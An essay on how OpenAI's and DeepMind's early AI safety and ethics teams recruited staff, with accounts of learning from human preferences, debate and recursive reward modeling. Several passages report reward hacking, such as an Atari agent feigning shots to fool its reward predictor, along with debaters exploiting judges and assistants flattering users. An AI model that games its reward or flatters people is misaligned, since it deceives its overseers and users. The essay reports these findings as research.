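OpenAI's first two safety researchers had doctorates in fields other than machine learning. Dario Amodei had studied physics at Princeton, where he worked on models of the brain, and did no machine learning until he was 28 or 29. He then worked at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI. Paul Christiano had a doctorate in theoretical computer science and wrote a blog about aligning advanced AI. The two had already written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with four other researchers. In July 2017 they were the entire safety team in an organisation of about 55 people.

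Amodei told Wiblin that a safety researcher needed a very strong background in machine learning and a deep interest in where AI was heading. He thought plenty of people had the interest, but skilled machine learning researchers were scarce. OpenAI did not "lower the machine learning bar at all" for safety candidates. It hired many people out of doctoral programmes, partly because its staff knew the professors. Others did a year or two of a doctorate, came for an internship and stayed. Amodei also pointed to his co-author Chris Olah, who had gone straight to Google without attending college, but said people like Olah had to prove more than everyone else.

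Amodei recommended preparing for OpenAI's test by rebuilding a model from a recent paper, which also let people outside these circles find out at home whether the work suited them. Those who found it addictive might have a future in the field, but those who found it painful would dislike any AI research, because such work would fill more than half of their time. The equipment cost about $1,000, and Amodei had considered buying it for 17-year-olds who couldn't afford it. Anyone could follow this advice without permission, but he also said that researchers tell one another a lot that never gets into the papers, which gave an advantage to people who already knew some researchers.

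### Daniel Ziegler's six weeks

Daniel Ziegler became interested in AI safety through effective altruism while studying computer science at MIT. His research there was in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program works as intended. He had helped prove that a file system would never lose its users' data. Stanford accepted him for a doctorate in machine learning, although he had little experience in the field.

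He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do, and he told Wiblin and Harris that he had no research ideas of his own that he thought would make a real difference to safety. He was also worried about his health because an online service that analysed his genetic data had wrongly suggested he had a rare heart condition.

After a couple of months off, Ziegler decided to apply to OpenAI and to MIRI. Amodei sent him a list of about fifty important papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Josh Achiam, a researcher on the safety team, had compiled the list. Ziegler and his housemate read one or two papers a day and chose a handful to reproduce. They could get a basic version working in about two days, but spent more than a week on the papers whose results they tried to match.

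They spent much of that time on problems that the papers didn't mention. Their version of one algorithm kept playing Atari games worse than OpenAI's did. When they compared the two programs, they found that OpenAI's converted the screen to greyscale and combined successive frames in a particular way before passing them to the network. These details mattered more than the bugs in their code. Another time they lost a week because a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, was silently blocking a signal that the network needed to learn.

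This was good preparation because OpenAI's interviewers asked candidates to write the same kind of code. Ziegler thought he got the job mostly by showing that he could write it quickly and make it work. A coding test could thus take the place of a doctorate, at least for an engineer. But Ziegler had already passed a demanding academic selection, with an MIT degree, research experience and a place at Stanford. He also knew people at OpenAI who could tell him what to read. He admitted that his knowledge was still shaky after six weeks and that he had got through his interviews without a firm grasp of some of the basics.

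MIRI also offered Ziegler a job. OpenAI ran experiments on neural networks, while MIRI was looking for mathematical foundations, and Amodei was suspicious of any safety research that experiments could not correct. Ziegler compared the two because he had decided to work on AI safety before choosing an employer, and was looking for the people with the best approach to it. Someone who just wanted a career in machine learning would have been more likely to compare OpenAI with Google. He picked OpenAI because it could test its ideas on techniques that people were likely to use in the coming decades.

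A couple of good software engineers did trials with OpenAI's safety team because they were concerned about AI, but they found the daily work of machine learning too frustrating. One of them went to work for MIRI.

Ziegler started in May 2018 as the team's first research engineer. He believed that without him the team would have had one engineer fewer for at least six months. By November the team had about six members, with more due to join. It was also advertising for a software engineer, who needed no machine learning experience and might build a website to collect people's feedback or make experiments run faster.

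### Catherine Olsson's route

Catherine Olsson joined OpenAI before Ziegler, but not to work on safety. She had spent three years on a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University and found it slow and solitary. In spring 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, whom she knew slightly from MIT, and asked whether he had any jobs. OpenAI hired her as a software engineer after a trial that she did in her afternoons and evenings.

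Olsson's first project, Universe, was a system that let AI programs practise on ordinary computer games. Amodei had hoped to use it for safety experiments, such as training a program on one racing game and watching how it misbehaved in another. She then helped measure how well OpenAI's software played the game Dota 2.

Olsson joined OpenAI partly because some of her friends worried about the long-term effects of AI and she wanted to find out why. The pay and prestige of a growing field also attracted her. She realised only after she arrived how few people were thinking seriously about the long term, and she began to steer her career towards it. Ziegler came to OpenAI because of a shared concern about AI's long-term effects, but Olsson developed much of hers on the job. She thought she had been lucky, since OpenAI might not have been hiring people like her if she had left university in a different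 year.

By 2018 she was at Google Brain. Her point that AI safety was not a single field was partly practical advice for would-be recruits. Proving theorems about decisions and training neural networks require very different skills, so a person who prepares for "AI safety" in general may end up qualified for neither. When Ziegler said that OpenAI's safety team had the most promising approach, she asked him, "Approach to what?" He answered that he wanted to be able to specify what powerful systems should do before companies had strong incentives to use them.

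Olsson's idea of safety included some of the work of ethics teams. She told Wiblin and Harris that software that treats people unfairly already conflicts with human values, and that giving it more power would not fix the problem. She advised people not to restrict themselves to teams with "safety" in their name.

### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

Ziegler joined OpenAI to extend work that had begun with the backflip experiment Jan Leike described. Three of the researchers behind the experiment were at OpenAI and three at DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train a system on a task that people can recognise but cannot easily define or demonstrate.

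The simulated robot, little more than a jointed leg, begins by moving at random. People compare two clips, each one or two seconds long. They can pick the better one, call the two equal, or say that the clips can't be compared, in which case the software discards the pair.

The reward predictor, the program that learns from these choices, is a neural network. It gives every moment of a clip a score and adds the scores up. If the totals for two clips are A and B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is

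e^A / (e^A + e^B)

where e is about 2.718. Equal totals give a chance of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Chess ratings are similar, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other.

The predictor learns to score clips from people's choices between them, without being given correct scores. Its guesses are poor at first. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the chance the predictor gave to the person's actual choice. Suppose it gave the left-hand clip a 73% chance. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chose that clip and 1.31 if they chose the other. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty, and clips that look more like a backflip come to score higher.

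Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot to earn high scores, and the software keeps showing people clips of the robot's latest attempts so that the predictor improves too.

Christiano and his co-authors also allowed for human error by assuming that people answered at random 10% of the time, which stopped the predictor from ever being more than 95% sure of a choice. They trained several predictors, averaged their scores, and asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. On some tasks, choosing pairs this way made the results worse.

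Christiano and colleagues reported that the robot learned its backflip from about an hour of human feedback, though Amodei remembered about 30 minutes of clicking. The researchers also tried the method on Atari games and standard robot exercises that already had a score, which they hid from the learner. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared hundreds or thousands of clips, spending three to five seconds on each. The system learned most of these tasks from between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback. People had to judge less than 1% of what it did, which made the method affordable.

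All of this suited the people OpenAI was hiring. A newcomer who could reproduce reinforcement learning papers could improve the algorithm without a theory of human values. Amodei wanted safety research to be like this. He told Jeff Kaufman, a blogger looking into the risks of advanced AI, that it should also be valuable as ordinary machine learning, because experiments would then expose its mistakes. Kaufman summarised their talk in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017).

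Kaufman asked why anyone needed altruistic reasons to do research that industry wanted anyway. Amodei replied that this research would pay off most in the long run, so companies would do too little of it. He added that the field had more promising ideas than researchers, and that what it explored depended heavily on what those researchers found interesting. If he was right, even a small team could make a difference by hiring people with an unusual interest.

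### From backflips to language

When Ziegler spoke to Wiblin and Harris in late 2018, he and about three colleagues were trying to apply the method to language. He admitted that nobody really cared about making robots do backflips. A system that gives advice is more useful but harder to judge, because a person who can spot a bad backflip at a glance may not notice a bad plan for a city's transport.

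Christiano called his proposed solution amplification. Someone gets ten minutes to answer a question, such as whether the transport plan is good. They can pass smaller questions, such as what it would cost and how much it would help the economy, to other people, who also get ten minutes and can split their questions further. The result is a huge tree of people who each do a little thinking. OpenAI would train AI systems to imitate these people instead of employing them all, and to predict the answer that the whole tree would reach.

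Geoffrey Irving, another member of the team, had proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which one won. Both schemes rely on people to reason well, and machine learning engineers were not trained to test how well people reason.

### A call for social scientists

This gap led the team to look for a different kind of recruit. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI, argued that researchers who want AI to do what people want must also study people. They wrote that most safety researchers concentrated on machine learning, and that this was not enough background for the experiments they had in mind.

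Their example of a debate is about where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller, who is judging the debate, learns something useful without knowing anything about passports beforehand. With a good judge, debate could produce better answers than the judge could reach alone. But AI systems trained only to win will say whatever persuades the judge, and they will learn to exploit a judge who is prejudiced or easily fooled.

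Language models in 2019 were too weak to hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters to find out how good human judges are. In one game they had tried, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie about which it is. The judge can't see the photograph. The debaters argue by drawing rectangles on it, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel. The honest player can win by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas, until revealing one pixel shows who is right.

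Honest players won most of these informal games, but Irving and Askell didn't trust the result. A judge could give each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, which a human liar would struggle to do but an AI might not. They needed people who could design experiments that avoided such giveaways.

They had also asked pairs of debaters to argue about a question in theoretical computer science before judges who knew nothing about the subject. In the first debate, the judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater didn't notice, and the dishonest one won. In a second debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to study such rules systematically, and to find out whether some people are reliably better judges, whether training helps, and whether skill at judging one subject carries over to others. They hoped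 to find "superjudges", by analogy with the amateurs who had beaten many professionals at forecasting world events.

These social scientists would have had a very different job from Alex Hanna's at Google. Hanna studied racial categories and their history, whereas Irving and Askell wanted to know when an individual can tell a true argument from a false one. The disciplines they listed included experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics and political science, but not sociology or anthropology. They mostly discussed aligning AI with one person's values, which they thought was hard enough, and left disagreements between groups for later.

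Some of Irving and Askell's ideas still overlapped with fairness research. They cited Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of facial analysis software as evidence of how hard it is to capture a concept such as gender. They also suggested an experiment on discrimination. Earlier researchers had sent employers about 5,000 CVs under names that sounded white or African American, and found that the name affected who got a reply. Irving and Askell wondered whether people would discriminate less if they first heard a debate about the candidate, since an argument based on a name might sound plainly racist.

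OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) reports that the organisation was advertising full-time posts for social scientists. Its researchers had helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and were still meeting people there regularly. This gave the team a way to find candidates who had never heard of effective altruism.

It is unclear how many of these posts OpenAI filled. In May 2020 Danny Hernandez, a research scientist at OpenAI, described four safety teams in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). One studied human feedback under Christiano, one tried to understand what happens inside neural networks, one worked on how a system can explore without doing damage, and one, called Foresight, measured progress in AI. None was a social science team, although a psychologist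 could have worked in Christiano's. Irving left for DeepMind. The article shows that OpenAI's safety researchers saw a need for other disciplines, but it isn't evidence that the team's membership changed much.

### Physicists and friends

Hernandez's own team, Foresight, had recruited mostly former physicists. He thought they suited it because most machine learning researchers were trying to beat the best existing results, whereas physicists "just want to understand things". The team found that language models improved smoothly and predictably as they got bigger. Tom Henighan, an experimental physicist on the team, became keen to apply to OpenAI after hearing an 80,000 Hours podcast. He is one of the few named examples of technical recruits whom 80,000 Hours helped to join a company's safety staff.

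Hernandez got his job through people he knew. His friend Tom Brown, a researcher on the backflip experiment, had persuaded him to take online courses and read *Superintelligence*. Hernandez then met someone at OpenAI and talked with them more and more often, and they eventually became his manager. Nobody wrote a job description for the post. Brown had joined in a similar way, after asking Brockman what he should learn.

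Hernandez recommended this method to others. He told listeners to find an expert among their acquaintances who could suggest what to learn in the next three months, then go back with the results and ask again. If the work was interesting, the expert would make more time for them, until they were in effect working for the expert. This is sensible advice because it lets both sides find out with little commitment whether they want to work together, but it is much less useful to someone whose friends know nobody in AI. OpenAI also had a more formal way in, a fellows programme for people with technical careers in other fields.

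### Open Philanthropy's grant

Before joining OpenAI, Hernandez had advised Open Philanthropy on how to attach forecasts to its grants. The funder had much closer ties to the safety team. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. In its grant announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

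Amodei and Christiano were thus OpenAI's whole safety team, and they also advised Open Philanthropy, one of its largest funders, and lived with a member of its board. Very few people worked on AI safety in 2017, and a funder that wanted expert advice would have found it hard to avoid people who might benefit from its money, so these ties don't mean that the grant was a favour to friends. But they left Open Philanthropy badly placed to hear that OpenAI was a poor choice, because two of the experts it would naturally have asked worked there.

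Some people in the wider community thought the grant was a poor choice. The blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* described it as Open Philanthropy's largest ever and said that its purpose was to buy Karnofsky's seat on the board. Open Philanthropy would have largely agreed about the purpose, since it had said publicly that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership. The post also argued that OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from organisations like MIRI that worked directly on controlling superintelligence. Ziegler's choice a year later fits that complaint, since he joined OpenAI although MIRI wanted him. But he had compared the two and thought OpenAI was doing the more useful work.

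Readers could learn about the shared house only because Open Philanthropy then published such ties with its grants. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of its staff and grantees. Its decision-makers still had to consider personal relationships before approving a grant, but outsiders could usually no longer see them.

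## How DeepMind hired for both kinds of team

When OpenAI's safety researchers began looking for social scientists in 2019, DeepMind had employed ethics staff for about two years and safety researchers for at least three. It hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega for its safety team in 2016, while already planning the ethics unit it announced in October 2017. Both teams were in London and belonged to the same company, with the same founders and the same fame to attract candidates, so the employer can't explain any difference in where their staff came from.

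The comparison is rough because DeepMind wanted different work from each team. Leike and his colleagues did technical research. The ethics unit was meant to do research, help DeepMind's engineers with ethical questions, and fund outside studies.

### The safety hires of 2016

All three safety recruits were research scientists with doctorates in mathematical subjects. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had worked as an engineer at Google, according to Business Insider. She also had the closest ties of the three to people worried about advanced AI, having co-founded the Future of Life Institute in Boston with the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They set it up to reduce threats to human survival, particularly from AI.

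Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge. He used ideas from information theory and from statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with huge numbers of particles, to study how a machine should make a series of decisions. Business Insider's biography of him mentions no connection to effective altruism, the rationalist community or an institute like Krakovna's, but it was only a few lines about degrees and research topics and could easily have left one out. If he had no such connection, DeepMind found one of its three new safety researchers in ordinary machine learning.

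Leike had links to both worlds. In *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he said he became interested in AGI and its safety in about 2012, while he was taking a master's degree, wondering what to do with his career and reading a lot online. He was working on software verification, the field Daniel Ziegler later came from, so his interest in AGI safety came before any training in AI.

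He then left Germany for the Australian National University to study under Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. Each extra bit of length halves the weight it gives a program. It uses the programs that fit its observations so far to predict the results of every possible sequence of actions, and picks the sequence with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would have to run infinitely many programs at once, but mathematicians can prove things about it.

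Leike proved that AIXI isn't the best possible agent in any objective sense, because its choices depend on which programs count as short, and that depends on the language they are written in. He also worked with MIRI, the institute in Berkeley, on what happens when several such agents meet. AIXI assumes that a computer could simulate its environment, but no computer could simulate AIXI, so it can't represent a world that contains another agent like itself. Leike and his collaborators defined variants that can represent one another. Given enough time, these agents learn to predict each other and reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could do better by changing only its own strategy.

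By 2016 Leike had worked with the rationalist community's main research institute and spent six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. But his doctorate also gave DeepMind an academic reason to notice him. Hutter had earlier supervised Shane Legg, one of the three founders who interviewed Leike, and Legg could judge a thesis on AIXI without consulting anyone in Oxford or Berkeley. It is unclear which connection got Leike the job, so the safety community should not be credited with every recruit who belonged to it.

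Leike had gone to Oxford intending to continue with theory. Meanwhile, DeepMind's software had learned to play Atari games and beaten a champion at Go, using neural networks that learned by trial and error. The little theory that existed implied that such systems shouldn't really work. Leike concluded that he would make more progress by experimenting on them, and that DeepMind was the better place to do it. When Robert Wiblin asked whether he had considered AI policy, he said it was important but that he knew nothing about it.

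He remained associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, and the safety team continued to collaborate with it. DeepMind and the institute also held joint seminars, where researchers in Oxford could get to know the team without applying for a position.

### Too few people with both qualifications

Leike told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that a shortage of people with both machine learning training and enthusiasm for safety held the field back far more than a lack of money did. Doctoral places were hard to get because many students were applying and so many senior researchers had left universities for industry that few remained to train them. DeepMind had probably contributed to these departures, and Leike mentioned that two famous professors sat across from his desk.

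People who qualified could get a well-paid job almost anywhere. DeepMind needed some of them to prefer safety, and effective altruism helped by giving them a reason to. But the movement could not produce a trained researcher in less than several years. Leike thought people who already cared about safety were often in too much of a hurry to start working on it. He told them to build their skills first and not to worry much if that meant doing ordinary AI research for a while.

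He also encouraged machine learning researchers who had never worked on safety to apply, and said that applicants didn't have to be mathematical geniuses. By December 2019 the requirements for research scientists had changed little. For research engineers, he suggested a master's degree in machine learning or experience training neural networks. Students early in a doctorate could apply for internships. He asked applicants to be excited about the problems but didn't require previous work on safety, so someone with Ortega's record could have applied as readily as someone with Krakovna's.

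Leike had found the field through online reading, yet he thought safety researchers now relied too much on blog posts, many of which were too vague to criticise or build on. He wanted researchers to write technical papers for conferences such as NeurIPS, in terms that other machine learning researchers would recognise. This would also have helped recruitment, since the people DeepMind was short of were more likely to read a conference paper than a safety forum.

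### What Leike's team studied

By late 2019 DeepMind's technical safety team had three groups. One worked out in theory what incentives an AI agent would have in different situations. Another studied trained agents by watching what they did and looking inside their neural networks. Leike led the third, which worked on getting agents to do what their users intended.

His group was extending the method that DeepMind and OpenAI had used to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Leike defended the method mainly by arguing that judging a task is easier than doing it. Someone who could never do a backflip can tell whether a robot has done one, so a machine can learn from people and still outperform them.

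He illustrated this with two machines that did something no human player would have done. OpenAI had trained a system to play a boat-racing game, and the boat ended up circling in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting buoys that reappeared and gave it more points. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a brilliant and very strange 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol and went on to win. Only the goal distinguishes the boat's mistake from AlphaGo's move, since the boat was meant to finish the race but was maximizing points instead. Training the machines to imitate people would have prevented both the circling and the 37th move.

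Agents trained on human judgements could also exploit loopholes. In the Atari game *Hero*, players earn points by shooting spiders. DeepMind's agent learned to stand close to a spider, fire, and turn away so that the shot missed. The program that predicted people's judgements had learned to reward shots that looked about to hit, so the agent could collect the reward repeatedly without killing the spider. People could close such loopholes by continuing to watch the agent and correct the predictor.

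That depends on people being able to tell what the agent is doing. If an AI system designed a computer chip, even an expert might not understand the whole design. Leike proposed training helper agents to evaluate one aspect each. One might test how fast the chip could calculate, while another might report on how hot it would get. A person would use their results to judge the design. If the heat report was also too hard to judge, the person could train more helpers to evaluate it, and continue until a human could check every remaining task. Leike called this recursive reward modeling. It resembles Paul Christiano's proposal at OpenAI to split a hard question into smaller ones, but Leike wanted to train agents that act in the world, whereas OpenAI concentrated on systems that answer questions.

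Leike acknowledged that helpers make mistakes and that agents trained on their results may make more. He thought many tasks would need three to five levels of helpers. If each level were 95% accurate and the errors multiplied, five levels would bring accuracy down to about 77%. Nobody knew whether errors would build up like this, because the team had done little work on the question. The scheme was still only an idea, and it was hard to test because a suitable task had to be too difficult for a person to judge directly but easy enough for the AI systems of 2019.

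The other limit was moral philosophy, where Leike doubted that the method would work well because it ultimately depends on some judgements that people can make with confidence. It is much less clear how to check whether a book has made moral progress than how to check a chip's speed.

### DeepMind Ethics & Society

Wired's *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* reported that the ethics unit had been in preparation for about 18 months, so planning began around April 2016. Reporters were then starting to ask about a deal in which a London hospital trust gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million NHS patients without their consent. SiliconANGLE linked the unit's launch to this controversy, which had grown in 2017 when regulators found fault with how the records were handled. The dates are consistent with the deal having prompted the unit, but they don't prove it.

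Neither of the unit's leaders was an academic. Sean Legassick came from technology consulting, and Verity Harding had been a government adviser before she joined Google's policy staff. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, so in hiring Harding, DeepMind recruited from its parent company, much as Margaret Mitchell recruited from other parts of Google.

In their launch statement, Legassick and Harding gave the unit two aims. It would support engineers who wanted to act on ethical principles in their work, and it would prepare the public to foresee what AI might do and to influence it. Their premise was that people should keep meaningful control of every AI system. According to IBTimes UK, they planned to study topics including privacy, the economic effects of automation, accountability, the management of AI's risks, and morality and values. The last two were close to the safety team's work.

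DeepMind also appointed six outside fellows to advise the eight staff. Telecompaper's *Google's DeepMind starts new, open, ethics unit* named four of them:

- Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute and wrote *Superintelligence*
- Diane Coyle, an economist
- Christiana Figueres, a diplomat who worked on climate change
- Jeffrey Sachs, an economist

A fifth was James Manyika, who chaired the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society*.

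Legassick and Harding had praised work from the fairness network, citing Julia Angwin's investigation of racism in criminal justice software and the writing of Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo as examples of good research on the effects of AI. Yet none of the five fellows had made a career in fairness research or civil-rights work. DeepMind seems to have chosen people who were already prominent in world affairs, along with Bostrom, the best-known writer on the dangers of superintelligence. His appointment also gave the ethics unit an adviser from the institute where Leike had worked.

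To help keep the fellows independent, DeepMind did not pay them or ask them to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it promised to publish all the unit's research in full. Mustafa Suleyman, another founder, told Wired that he wanted DeepMind's systems to respect human rights and the equality and civil-rights laws of the previous 60 years. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch was less impressed, and wanted the company to name the members of its separate ethics board. She had a point, because DeepMind had named six unpaid advisers but not the members of a board that might have had more power.

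The unit's planned academic partners were more balanced than its fellows. They included the AI Now Institute in New York, which Crawford had co-founded, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, according to The Verge Today's *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017).

### William Isaac and Iason Gabriel

The ethics team did recruit from the fairness network when it hired William Isaac. Before joining DeepMind, he had advised the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, and his study of Oakland police data with Kristian Lum was already well known among fairness researchers. He was the kind of recruit the launch statement had described, a social scientist who could test an algorithm and had worked with a human-rights organisation. Isaac was also affiliated with Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, where an AGI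 specialist at DeepMind also had ties.

Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, joined DeepMind in 2017. For a time he was the only philosopher at any leading AI laboratory, according to TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which summarises a profile in the Guardian. He had been teaching at Oxford, where he wrote about effective altruism. His article "Effective Altruism and Its Critics" examined the complaint that the movement paid too little attention to equality and rights.

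It is unclear how DeepMind found Gabriel or Isaac. Gabriel worked in a city where the company already had contacts, and Isaac had published on a subject that the unit wanted to study, but many other people could have fit those descriptions. It is fairly easy to reconstruct how Krakovna and Leike came to DeepMind, partly because people in the safety community kept asking them and their colleagues for career advice, while no charity was interviewing ethics staff about how to get their kind of job.

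When Gabriel arrived, the people thinking about harm from AI had already split into an ethics camp and a safety camp. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the argument between people focused on near-term problems and people worried about the far future was polarising and unhelpful. In 2019 he counted fairness among DeepMind's safety efforts, alongside topics such as defending neural networks against deliberately misleading inputs.

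### Whose values?

Gabriel's paper "Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment" (2020) took up the safety team's central question, asking whether agents should do what their users intend, as Leike wanted. An AI system might follow a person's literal instructions, what they meant by them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were better informed, their interests, or moral values. These often conflict. Suppose someone who is trying to give up smoking tells an assistant to order cigarettes. The instruction and the intention are clear, but ordering them would go against the person's interests and considered preferences. Other users may clearly intend something that would harm somebody else, so obeying the user can't be enough.

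Gabriel thought researchers should choose an AI system's moral principles by looking for ones that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair. He didn't think they should try to discover the true moral theory and program it in, because people disagree deeply about morality and whoever picked the theory would be imposing it on everyone else.

He considered three ways to find them. The first is to look for beliefs that already have support across many cultures, such as those behind human rights. The second, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what rules people would choose if they did not know their position in society. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting or a similar procedure.

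Gabriel acknowledged that making a machine follow any set of values is hard, but he thought choosing the values was harder. An engineer could reasonably disagree about which is harder. Until researchers can get a system to follow some principles reliably, it may not matter much which ones a philosopher recommends, and a company can choose a passable list and improve it later.

However, the two problems are harder to separate than this objection assumes. When DeepMind and OpenAI tried their method on Atari games, contractors judged clips using a one- or two-sentence description, and few people would disagree about what counts as playing such a game well. If contractors judge a system's advice about abortion or immigration in the same way, the choice of contractors becomes a choice of values, even if nobody intends it. Leike, a member of the safety team, had already named moral philosophy as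 a subject his own method might not handle. Gabriel was working on this gap, which Leike could see but was not trained to fill.

### What became of the ethics unit

DeepMind planned to expand the unit from eight people to about 25 within a year, but it is unclear whether it did. In December 2019 Leike mentioned an ethics research team and a policy team besides the three safety groups. This suggests that DeepMind had by then separated two kinds of work that Harding and Legassick had meant to combine, although Leike was only listing the company's teams in passing.

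Google later reorganised the people around them several times. It merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023. In April 2024 it moved the Responsible AI teams from its research division into the merged company to bring them closer to where its models were built, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*.

In late August 2026, DeepMind was again preparing to move people out, this time a team of about 90 who would join Google's global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) described the move as part of a wider reorganisation. Some members feared that the team would lose independence. It is unknown how many of them, if any, had come through the 2017 unit.

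The team's duties no longer fitted the old division between ethics and safety. Its members tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. DIGITIMES called it a safety team in the headline and a responsibility team in the report. A group like this needs weapons specialists and psychologists, and neither fairness conferences nor effective altruist career advice would be an obvious way to find all of them.

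DeepMind was also becoming less separate from Google. By August 2026 Demis Hassabis was no longer its chief executive, and three engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California.

### Philosophers at DeepMind in 2026

Gabriel was still at DeepMind in 2026, leading a team of philosophers and social scientists. In their 267-page report on AI agents, they treat alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. A system can satisfy one party at the expense of another. An assistant that learns to please its user, for example, may simply flatter them. Gabriel calls this "social reward hacking", adapting "reward hacking", the safety researchers' term for cases like the *Hero* agent, which earned its reward without killing the spider. According to TNW, his work is part of the reason Google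 trains its models not to pretend to be people.

Helen King, who sets DeepMind's strategy on responsible AI, compared the company to a knife-maker, who can't control how customers use a knife but can cover the blade and warn them. The comparison may understate what ethics staff can achieve, because Google can retrain or withdraw a chatbot after release, while a knife-maker has no control over a knife once it's sold.

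By September 2026 the company had also started the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Legg, Hassabis and Manyika, the former ethics fellow who had since become a Google executive, introduced it with a call for interdisciplinary thinking. In one essay, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggested that AGI might arrive as a society of many cooperating agents instead of a single mind. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two of DeepMind's safety researchers, wrote another on why people should be able to read an AI system's reasoning and check it for deception. Stephen Cave, who had run the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, wrote one on what a good future with AGI might look like.

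DeepMind hired its next philosopher, Henry Shevlin, from the same centre, where he was associate director. He started in May 2026 with the title "Philosopher", to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and preparing for AGI, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. The Prosthetic Gods podcast *Are Chatbots Conscious?* introduced him as DeepMind's first in-house philosopher, although Gabriel had arrived nine years earlier.

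Shevlin's subjects would have been hard to assign to either of the original teams, since machine consciousness is neither a question about discrimination nor a way of making a system obey its users. His route to the job was more familiar, as DeepMind had named the Leverhulme Centre as a partner when it launched its ethics unit, the year he came to Cambridge. He arranged to go on teaching there part-time, as Leike had kept his association with Oxford.

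## What staff did when they disagreed with the company

Timnit Gebru left Google on 2 December 2020, and OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure 27 days later. Colleagues followed both of them and helped them start new organisations. The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation disappoints them, voice (complaining from inside) and exit (leaving). He thought loyal members would keep trying voice for longer before leaving.

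Many people think ethics staff were loyal to the people AI harms, while safety staff were loyal to a mission or a movement. If so, one would expect the two groups to have complained about different things and left for different reasons.

### Two years of complaints at Google

Most of the early complaints at Google were about how it treated its employees. In autumn 2018, soon after Gebru arrived, she and another researcher, Katherine Heller, told their managers that people at another institution had accused a man in Jeff Dean's division of sexual harassment. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell then raised the matter with Dean over lunch, Bloomberg reported. They also told him that managers seemed to habitually undermine women. Mitchell said that colleagues left her out of meetings and email chains, and that vague complaints about her personality had kept her from being promoted. Dean said he had not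 heard the harassment claims and would look into them. He did not accept that Mitchell's treatment was related to her gender.

Soon afterwards, Dean put the accused man in charge of a major research project. Dean dismissed him in July 2019 for what people familiar with the case called "leadership issues". The man threatened to sue, and Google's lawyers suggested that the women who had reported him find their own lawyers. Google told Bloomberg that it began investigating as soon as it heard the claims, and that many of the accounts were inaccurate.

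Gebru also argued to executives that Google supported too few of the world's languages and neglected some that millions of people speak in East Africa, where her family came from. Google replied that it was working on translation for 100 languages and planned to reach 1,000. In public the company seemed proud of her, and in autumn 2019 it gave her a diversity award.

### What "Stochastic Parrots" argued

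In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and four others. They asked whether large language models could be too big (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Google had trained BERT, which helped run its search engine, on 16 gigabytes of text, while OpenAI had trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on 570 gigabytes.

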